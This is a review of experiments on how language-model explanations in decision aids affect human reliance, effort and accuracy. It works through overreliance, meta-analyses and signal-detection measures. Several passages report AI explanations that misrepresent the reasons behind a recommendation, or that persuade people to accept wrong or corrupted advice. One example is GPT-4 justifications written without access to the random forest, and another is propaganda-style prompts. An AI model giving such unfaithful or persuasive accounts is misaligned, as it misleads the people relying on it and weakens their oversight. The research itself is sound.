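# Language models as explainers in decision support: effects on effort, trust and accuracy

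## What does a language model add to a decision aid, and how is its help measured?

A decision aid is software that takes in the facts of a case and recommends a choice to a person who makes the final decision. A hospital may use one to judge which patients are likely to return, and a court may use one to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. For a long time, aids gave the recommendation alone or with a confidence figure or a chart of the factors behind it. Many now add text from a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which generates prose after training on very large amounts of text. The added text may explain, support or argue against the recommendation. Researchers study whether people who read it make better decisions and how much effort the reading takes.

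In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from a profile listing gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours. A random forest, a statistical model that combines the votes of many decision trees, had already made a prediction for each profile and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4 then wrote a short comment on each entry in the profile. When the forest predicted an income above $50,000, one comment might be that a professional occupation makes a high income more likely, and another that being divorced makes it less likely.

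The comments contain no facts about the person that aren't in the profile. They apply general knowledge of how pay varies with schooling or age to the individual case, in language that anyone can read without training. GPT-4, which wrote the comments, was right only 59% of the time when Li and colleagues asked it to predict the incomes, though newer models have long overtaken it.

### Where the reasons come from

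GPT-4 had no access to the random forest's workings. Its instructions contained the profile, the prediction and a request to show how each feature could support that prediction. Li and colleagues describe the result as a justification, which need not match how the forest reached its prediction. The comment on education would have been the same even if the forest had put nearly all its weight on working hours.

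Language models do a different job when they put feature scores into words. A feature score is a number for how far one entry pushed a prediction up or down, and the best-known methods for producing such scores are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the entries of a case, records how the prediction moves, and fits a weighted sum to the movements; the weights are the scores. SHAP takes the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case, and divides it among the entries using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Both methods produce signed numbers, which a language model can turn into a sentence such as "Occupation raised the estimate most, and age lowered it a little." That sentence is based on how the prediction model behaved, but it can still be wrong, because the scores only summarise what the model did and the language model may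 add details that the scores don't support. In one version of their aid, Li and colleagues used LIME scores to set the order of GPT-4's comments, but not their wording.

Often the same chatbot gives both a recommendation and the reasons for it. This does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports the reasons that actually produced the recommendation. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, a literature review by Eigner and Händler (2024), lists false rationalisations that diverge from the true reasons behind an output among the known risks of language models.

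Here, "advisor" means the AI system whose recommendation a person may follow or reject, which may or may not be a language model. An "explanation" is text that accompanies a recommendation and gives reasons for it, whether or not those reasons produced it. The source of the reasons limits what a reader can learn from them. If the writer of an explanation had no access to the advisor, the explanation contains no information about how the advisor went wrong, and it can expose a bad recommendation only where a second look at the case would also do so. Feature scores, by contrast, may show that the advisor relied on something irrelevant.

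### Attitude, behaviour and effort

Trust is a person's attitude to the advisor, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often the person's final decision follows the recommendation. The two can easily differ. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

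Neither measure shows whether the person followed the correct recommendations, so researchers have to sort the cases by whether the advisor was correct. Overreliance is following the advisor when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is correct. Calibrated reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

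One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. Psychologists first studied it in cockpits. They distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. An aid that makes a recommendation on every case mostly risks errors of commission. The usual explanation for the bias is that people put less effort into checking because checking is work, the machine seems better at analysis, and they are sharing the task with it. An explanation from the aid could reduce the bias by making suggestions easier to check, but it could also make a suggestion look as though somebody had already checked it. I know of no way to tell which happens without testing.

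Researchers also measure overreliance in more than one way. Suppose an advisor gives 24 wrong recommendations on yes-or-no questions. Alone, a person would answer 14 of these questions correctly and make the same mistake as the advisor on the other 10. After seeing the advice, the person abandons 4 of the 14 correct answers, and so agrees with 14 wrong recommendations in total. Researchers who count all agreement with wrong advice, as Li and colleagues do, would report 14 out of 24, or 58%. Researchers who count only the correct answers lost compared with the person's unaided performance would report 4. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that counted all agreement with wrong advice and ten that worked from the person's first answer.

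Simply counting how often people agree with wrong advice includes mistakes they would have made anyway. Counting changed answers avoids this, but the experimenter must first ask people to answer without advice, which may change how they treat the advice afterwards. Li and colleagues instead used a comparison group that decided without advice, and calculated how often its answers matched the advisor's wrong ones. This gives a baseline with which the groups that received advice can be compared.

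Error recovery means rejecting wrong advice and reaching the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice leaves only the correct answer, but with four options a person may reject the advice and still choose another wrong answer.

Researchers also measure cognitive load, the mental effort that a task and its presentation demand. They time people, ask them how demanding the task felt (5 of the 22 experiments did so) or count how much they read. All of these measures are imperfect. A fast decision may be easy or careless, and Li and colleagues treat reading fewer comments as a sign of lower load, which is a reasonable but indirect inference.

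### One identity for accuracy

Most of these measures fit into one line of arithmetic. Let q be the advisor's accuracy, G the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and R the rate of error recovery, meaning the share of wrong recommendations on which the person still reaches the correct answer. Then

accuracy = q × G + (1 − q) × R

Every correct decision is made on a case where the advisor was either right or wrong. This holds regardless of the decision-maker's psychology, provided each case has one correct answer.

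Take 100 income profiles and an advisor that is right on 76. A person follows 65 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones. Now add an explanation that makes the person readier to agree:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 76) | 65 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 24) | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected (of 24) | 10 | 5 |
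| Reliance (of 100) | 79 | 89 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 75 |

A researcher who measured only reliance would find a ten-point rise, and one who measured only accuracy would find no change, even though the person now catches half as many of the advisor's mistakes.

The weights explain how so large a change can have so little effect on accuracy. With q at 0.76, a percentage point of G adds about three times as much to accuracy as a percentage point of R, so a large loss of vigilance can lower accuracy only slightly or be offset by a small rise in G. If the advisor were right only half the time, and G and R in each condition stayed as they were, accuracy would fall from 64% without the explanation to 56% with it. Experimenters set q when they choose their cases, so a finding of "no effect on accuracy" may not hold at a different q.

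The identity also shows that, to beat the advisor, a person must correct more wrong recommendations than they reject right ones. Someone who follows every recommendation scores 76. The person in the example rejects 11 right recommendations and corrects 10 wrong ones, and with the explanation rejects 6 and corrects 5, so they score 75 both times. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so the pair must beat the unaided person as well as the advisor. Many experiments use a lower standard, often called augmentation, which requires only that people do better with the AI than without it.

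### Explanations before language models

By 2020 a number of experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of them the advisor was much better at the task than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the advisor alone was right 87% of the time. The help brought people closer to the advisor's accuracy, but using the advisor's answers alone would have been more accurate.

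Bansal and colleagues therefore used an advisor that was about as accurate as the participants. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered four-option questions from the American law-school admission test. The advisor was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some people saw its recommendation with a confidence figure. Others also saw a one-sided explanation, which argued only for the recommendation, or a two-sided one, which argued for and against it. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. An adaptive version gave both sides only when the advisor's confidence was low.

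The advice produced complementarity on beer reviews, where people scored 82% alone and 89% with the recommendation and confidence figure. Adding a one-sided explanation gave 88%, and no kind of explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the recommendation and confidence figure alone on any task. Although the average stayed flat, G and R moved in opposite directions on the beer reviews and the test questions, where one-sided explanations helped people when the advisor was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the advisor's mistakes there. Participants liked explanations more than the scores warranted. Of those who got adaptive, human-made explanations of the beer reviews, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who got only the confidence figure.

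For that experiment, Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that could write reasonable explanations for the admission-test questions, so one of them wrote short ones by hand, including supporting arguments for wrong options. A language model now produces such text in seconds. The simplest description of what it adds to a decision aid is probably this ability to argue for any option in ordinary prose, with almost no human effort.

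Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) reported similar results in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. They found that an AI prediction tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation affected accuracy. Participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

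Later meta-analyses pooled many experiments by expressing each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles. People given a recommendation and an explanation did better than people with no help, with a standardised difference of 0.59. Compared with people given only the recommendation, the difference was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Adding an explanation therefore had no detectable effect, though the interval allows for a modest benefit or a small harm.

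*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.23. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give the subject less attention. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered far more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. They guess that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

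The common view in 2024 was that advice helps, that explanations add little to it, and that they can lead people to accept the advisor's errors. Later work has qualified this view somewhat. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles and found that explanations added 0.09 to the effect of a recommendation alone. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the figure drops to 0.07 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, suggests that the average hides a split. Explanations were associated with complementarity where participants received feedback on outcomes, and with losses where they received none. Feedback cannot fully explain the difference, since Bansal and colleagues gave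 it after every answer and still found that explanations brought no gain over a confidence figure.

The newest synthesis covers only generative AI, the class of systems that includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers. The overall pattern held, with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53 and trailing the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. But this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The identity gives another reason for caution. When the advisor is stronger than the person, an explanation that only made people agree more often, whether the advice was right or wrong, would also raise their accuracy over working alone.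 A study has to report G and R separately to distinguish this effect from better judgement.

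## Do language-model explanations make decisions more accurate?

A fair test of explanations gives everyone recommendations of the same quality and varies only the accompanying text. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues ran such a test with 320 people from an online panel in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Marusich also worked on the 2020 experiment that found no conclusive benefit from an older kind of explanation. In the 2026 study, OpenAI's GPT-4o both made the predictions and wrote the explanations.

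Half of the participants judged whether people in a US census earned more than a threshold that the researchers converted to $108,000 in today's money. The other half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course, given facts such as their study time, absences and earlier failures. GPT-4o judged roughly 72–76% of the incomes and 67–69% of the students correctly. Each participant made six practice judgements and then 20 more, and learned after every answer whether it was correct.

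A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also read an explanation generated with one of three prompts, which differed only in their final instruction. One prompt asked for an explanation, one for a "persuasive style", and one for a "propaganda and logical fallacies style". For the same student, the neutral explanation cited a record without failed classes, while the propaganda-style one described the student as "destined to pass" and any other view as a "baseless attack". The explanations were similar in length and appeared word by word, with the answer buttons shown only at the end, to discourage skimming.

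Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that it would fall as the text grew more persuasive. People followed GPT-4o more often when they read the neutral text than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive text had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. The increase tapered off with the extreme text, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. Li and colleagues also found no significant gain in accuracy in their first experiment with GPT-4's comments on income profiles.

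The researchers then found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory. It also rests on few cases, since someone who saw 20 predictions saw only about five to seven wrong ones.

The finding about wrong predictions is plausible, but it is no firmer than the finding that accuracy stayed flat. On a yes-or-no question, each extra agreement gains a correct answer if the prediction is right and loses one if it is wrong. If agreement rises while accuracy stays exactly level, half of the extra agreements must be with wrong predictions, even though at most about a third of all predictions are wrong. But the experiment did not establish that accuracy stayed exactly level. Suppose the text made people five percentage points more likely to agree with any prediction, right or wrong. With an advisor that is right 70% of the time,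 accuracy would rise by two points, and a comparison between groups of 80 people would probably miss that.

Two other exploratory results are consistent with this. The share of people who scored higher than GPT-4o on their questions was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral text, 23% with mildly persuasive text and 24% with extremely persuasive text. The drop with persuasive text was not significant. People who read the extremely persuasive text took longer to answer after it had finished appearing, but were no more accurate.

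Gains and losses also cancelled out in experiments without language models. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared a recommendation alone with two kinds of explanation, one of which showed the system's predicted outcome. People who saw the predicted outcome followed more of the correct recommendations but also overrode fewer of the wrong ones. Accuracy in all three groups was between 65.5% and 66.9%.

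### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported a much more favourable result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, but on only one of their two tasks. They ran three studies with university students from scientific and technical fields and paid them for each correct answer.

Two of the studies used RAVEN matrices, puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that follow a hidden rule, and the solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight options. In the staged study, 27 students first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, though it did not improve their accuracy.

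In the staged study, the explanation was three or four lines of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one half and a heatmap from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, for the other. To make the heatmap, the researchers blacked out one small square of the image at a time, recorded how much DCNet's score for its chosen answer changed, and coloured the squares that changed it most. Neither kind of explanation helped people catch mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The study had too few students to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

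The students' initial confidence did predict reliance. When their own answer differed from the AI's, the least confident switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36% of the time, a pattern that is useful only if confident people tend to be right.

The other puzzle study compared five groups of 20 students. One group worked alone, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either a Claude explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that DCNet gave to each option. Each group worked on ten puzzles, six of which the AI had answered correctly. Seeing the AI's answer made students substantially more accurate than working alone, but none of the additions raised accuracy significantly further. Students who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy and recovered from the most errors, and those who read Claude's explanations recovered from the fewest,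 but these differences could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly loose because Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles for each condition to get the same six-to-four split, and the advice came from Claude in one group and DCNet in another.

Explanations made a large difference in the third study, which used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. Of the 80 students, those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%. Students also scored higher with GPT-5's explanations than with probabilities or with short explanations written by human experts.

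The accuracy identity confirms the figure. Students with explanations followed 89.2% of the right answers and reached the correct answer on 47.5% of the questions that GPT-5 got wrong:

0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5

Twenty students answering ten questions give 200 answers, so these rates correspond to following 107 of 120 right recommendations and correcting 38 of 80 wrong ones. The students beat GPT-5's own 60% because they corrected more wrong answers than the 13 right ones they rejected. Whether they achieved complementarity is less certain, because no group took the LSAT questions unaided.

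The group with explanations had the highest rates of both agreement with right advice and recovery from wrong advice. Text that merely persuaded people to agree could not have produced both results. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model's explanation can improve judgement, but the experiment was very small. The recovery rate depends on only the four questions GPT-5 got wrong. Each question is worth ten points of accuracy, so the 24-point gap amounts to about two and a half questions. If GPT-5's text happened to reveal the correct answer on one or two of those four, much of the gain in recovery would disappear with a different set of questions. Adding students without adding questions would not solve this problem.

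The explanations may also have helped some participants simply by making the LSAT options easier to read. Cohen and colleagues required sufficient English but did not test it, and a plain restatement of a densely worded option would help a weaker reader whether or not it improved their reasoning.

### Why the two tasks might differ

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of an explanation must suit the task. A puzzle solver has to translate a sentence about shapes back into shapes, which takes effort, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. This can be only part of the reason, since the expert explanations were also in words and helped less.

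*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants tried to tell human-written posts from AI rewrites, a task entirely about language. With ordinary model-written hints on what to look for, participants were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 63.7% when the hints came from a model the researchers had trained on records of human decisions.

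The two tasks also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to add the counts to its prompt. GPT-5 was newer and was working in the medium it handles best. The probabilities were also informative in different ways, since DCNet often spread them over several options, while GPT-5 frequently gave very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations, because the task, model, text and probabilities all changed together.

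Their prompts also differed between the tasks, which may matter a good deal. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to choose the best option and explain it. For the LSAT, they asked GPT-5 to describe every option in a sentence or two and relate it to the question, so a student could read something about the correct answer even when GPT-5 had chosen another. This is closer to evidence-only assistance, which gives people material for judging a case without arguing for a verdict, than to the one-sided text that Marusich and colleagues tested. The contrast between the tasks may therefore owe as much to what the text covered as to whether the problem was visual or verbal. Giving LSAT solvers an explanation of only the chosen option could test this.

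Cohen and colleagues also worked out how accurate decisions would be under what they call selective automation, where people do not have the last word on every puzzle. If the gap between DCNet's two most probable options exceeds ten percentage points, the rule takes DCNet's answer. Otherwise it keeps the student's. This gave the highest accuracy in the puzzle study, because it stops people from overriding the AI where it is confident and usually right, and leaves them the doubtful cases.

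The researchers fixed the ten-point threshold before looking at the students' results, but they applied the rule to existing answers from the 20 students who had seen probabilities. No new group tested it, and the researchers treat it only as a benchmark. The rule also requires an advisor that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. On the LSAT questions, following the rule would probably have meant accepting many of GPT-5's mistakes.

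### Smaller studies and simulated readers

At first sight, a small study in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) strongly favours explanations. "Trust" here means a rating that one member of an online network gives another, not a person's attitude to an AI. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to infer a missing rating from the ratings around it, with and without a language model's step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher.

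Each question appeared twice in the questionnaire, so some of the improvement may come from seeing it again. More importantly, nobody saw the model's answer without the reasoning. Wang and colleagues hid the final answer to make people read the text, but most readers would reach it by following the steps. The study therefore compares help with no help, where earlier research also found large gains, and does not measure what the explanation adds to a recommendation. The volunteers were new to the subject, so the text may have taught them how to do the task, which would be a real but different kind of benefit.

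Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but they used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. They collected 2,730 judgements from the models about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The same two models had written the explanations, which put SHAP scores into prose. In most comparisons, the models acting as readers saw the scores whether or not they saw the prose, so the experiments tested what the prose added.

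The explanations did not detectably improve accuracy. When the models had to estimate how far off a forecast was, they were right 41.7% of the time without an explanation and 39.2% with one. In another experiment, some of the models received an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively, so the mismatched explanation raised confidence about as much as the matching one. The estimates are imprecise, and Lukassen and colleagues do not claim to have shown that explanations have no effect on accuracy.

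Their last experiment did find a clear effect. The researchers corrupted the past consumption figures used in the forecasts, making winter weeks look low and summer weeks high, and asked readers to judge whether each forecast was reliable. Readers flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable without the explanation, but only 15% with it. The explanations were faithful, but they made suspicious figures sound sensible.

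Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would do worse than these models, because fluent text sways people easily, but they have no human data. Their study identifies a specific failure to look for in experiments with people.

It also shows how much a result depends on the share of bad cases. In normal weeks, the explanation raised correct judgements from 95.0% to 98.3%, a gain that was not quite significant. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the explanation lowers overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7% if half of the weeks are corrupted, but raises it from 91.8% to 94.2% if only one week in twenty is. Even then, readers miss more of the bad forecasts with the explanation than without it.

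### What happens as the advisor gets better

The same thing happens whenever an advisor improves. If the advisor's accuracy is q, the accuracy identity implies that one extra point of agreement with right advice offsets q / (1 − q) lost points of recovery. The last column below uses a hypothetical explanation that raises agreement with right advice by 2 points and lowers recovery by 30.

| Advisor's accuracy | Lost points of recovery offset by one point of agreement | Change in overall accuracy from the invented explanation |
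|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | −10.8 points |
| 76% | 3.2 | −5.7 points |
| 90% | 9 | −1.2 points |
| 95% | 19 | +0.4 points |
| 99% | 99 | +1.7 points |

When an advisor is right 60% of the time, the harm from the explanation is easy to notice. When it is right 95% of the time, the explanation appears to improve accuracy slightly. But if the share of wrong recommendations that people correct falls from 50% to 20%, the number that go uncorrected rises from 2.5 to 4 in every hundred cases. The better the advisor, the harder it is to notice this loss of oversight from average accuracy. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that people can score well with an accurate system by merely complying with it, so their score doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

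If all mistakes are equally harmful, four uncaught errors are arguably an acceptable trade for two more points of agreement across the other 95 cases. That is not so where the advisor's mistakes are more harmful than the person's, or where an organisation keeps a human in the process specifically to catch them. Even when the trade is acceptable, it does not justify keeping the human, since someone who agrees with everything adds nothing to the advisor's accuracy.

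*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, 46 of which it had answered correctly. A form of help called Top-2 assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not significant. In general, people who saw the model's output on these low-confidence questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though independent judgement was most needed there.

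People may behave differently depending on how good their advisor is, which the arithmetic so far has not taken into account. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly assigned the quality of the AI that advised them. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, and were less accurate than those with the worse one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

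Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort. In his mathematical model, a recruiter sees the AI's signal and estimates the probability that the candidate is good. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, checking isn't worth the effort and the recruiter follows the AI. A more precise AI produces more of these clear-looking cases, so the recruiter checks less often and misses some mistakes that a check would have caught. Accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and perfect again when the AI never errs, but lower in between. This result assumes that a check always finds the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if checks were fallible, accuracy would follow a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs.

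Other theorists disagree about how inevitable such a dip is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among several projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result. Performance can fall only when the worker overestimates the AI and withdraws too much effort. Explanations that raise confidence without raising accuracy could cause such an overestimate, but none of these studies has tested that link directly.

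Paying people for accuracy does not easily get them to check an AI's answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers a worker whose pay depends on how accurate the final answers are. If the AI errs once in a hundred cases, even perfect checking raises accuracy by only one percentage point, so it adds little to the worker's pay. As the AI approaches perfection, the employer's cost of keeping the worker checking grows without limit.

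Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people searching images for a target missed it more often when fewer images contained it. In one study, where 10% of the images contained targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling several people's judgements did not reduce the misses. An accurate AI advisor's mistakes are similar rare targets, although these people were not checking AI advice. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with AI coding agents and found that they caught hidden defects more often straight after a visible failure. This advantage shrank once a correct result came in between.

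It is difficult to measure how often people recover from a very good advisor's errors, because the errors are rare. Cohen and colleagues showed each student four wrong answers in ten questions. If an advisor is right 95% of the time, a student would need about 80 questions to see four wrong answers. Researchers usually avoid this by including extra mistakes, but frequent mistakes give people a reason to stay alert, so recovery rates in these experiments are probably higher than in routine use.

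## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

If people follow more of the correct recommendations after reading explanations, they may have become better at recognising correct advice. Or they may just have become more willing to accept any advice, in which case they will follow more of the wrong recommendations too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, provides a separate measure of each change.

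### Readiness to accept and ability to discriminate

The theory assumes that every recommendation leaves the person with some impression of how plausible it is. Right recommendations seem more plausible on average, but some wrong recommendations seem more plausible than some right ones. In the standard model, these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. The person sets a threshold and accepts any recommendation that seems more plausible than that.

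Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative c means that the person leans towards accepting. Researchers estimate both from G, the share of right recommendations that the person accepts, and F, the share of wrong ones:

d′ = z(G) − z(F)

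c = −½ × [z(G) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Someone who accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. If they lower their threshold by half a standard deviation, they accept 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. If their d′ instead doubles to 2 and c stays at 0, they also accept 84% of right advice, but only 16% of wrong advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that the design of an aid can shift how much evidence people require even when accuracy and agreement rates stay the same.

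The best threshold depends on how good the advisor is. If the advisor's accuracy is q and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold in the model is ln((1 − q) / q) / d′. When sensitivity is low and the advisor is good, this is so far below zero that the person should accept nearly all advice. For example, on yes-or-no questions with an advisor that is right 76% of the time, a person with a d′ of 0.5 who sets the threshold perfectly scores 76.1%, hardly better than the advisor alone. A d′ of 1 gives 78.4%, and a d′ of 2 gives 87.6%. Complementarity on such questions therefore requires people to discriminate well, and they can't make up for poor discrimination by becoming more or less willing to accept advice in general.

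People seem to be poor at telling right AI advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person's own answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.6, so people discriminated poorly and were also reluctant to switch. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, while people's final answers were right in about 52%, so they would have done better by always switching.

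An explanation that only lowered the threshold would have helped people like these. Berger and colleagues propose a different remedy. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people's accuracy was close to chance. Nobody has to judge advice, but the method needs a second person in 22–49% of cases.

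### Five ways to present an answer to an exam problem

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested language-model explanations on high-school graduates, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they could not easily check the answers themselves. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

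Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The other two groups read text by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which received the problem and R1's answer. One of these groups read a one-sided text, in which V3 had to explain why the answer was correct. The other read a two-sided text, in which V3 had to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

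The acceptance rates below come from the paper, and d′ and c follow from them by the formulas above.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided text | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
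| Two-sided text | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support as sharp a contrast as they draw. They conclude that only two-sided text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing. But people who saw the trace were as accurate as people who saw two-sided text, and accepting more answers could not by itself have raised their accuracy, because half the answers were wrong. The trace group also had the highest d′ of the five groups, though by a trivial margin. Even people who saw one-sided text told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw only the answer.

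The two displays differ mainly in c, which reflects how ready people are to accept an answer. People who saw the two-sided text were about as ready to accept an answer as the answer-only group, while the trace made people readier. Almost all of the additional answers they accepted were right, and they accepted wrong answers at the same rate as the answer-only group.

Compared with one-sided text, two-sided text reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, so much of its effect was a general increase in caution. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons given against its answer were mistakes someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or dropping a factor of one half. Reasons like these can cast doubt on any answer, which may explain the added caution.

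The statistical tests also don't fully support the conclusion. Palod and colleagues used a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between problems. People judged answers less accurately with the answer alone than with two-sided text (p = 0.032), and were more likely to accept a wrong answer with one-sided text than with two-sided text (p = 0.017). But two-sided text did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with the answer alone (p = 0.156), and how accurately people judged answers did not differ significantly between two-sided text and the trace (p = 0.933). The regression compared every display with two-sided text, so it did not directly test the trace against the answer alone.

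Those were the only two significant results among twelve comparisons of people's judgements, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The raw difference in accuracy between two-sided text and the answer alone was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The d′ values are also imprecise, each with a standard error of about 0.18 even if all the judgements in a group are treated as independent.

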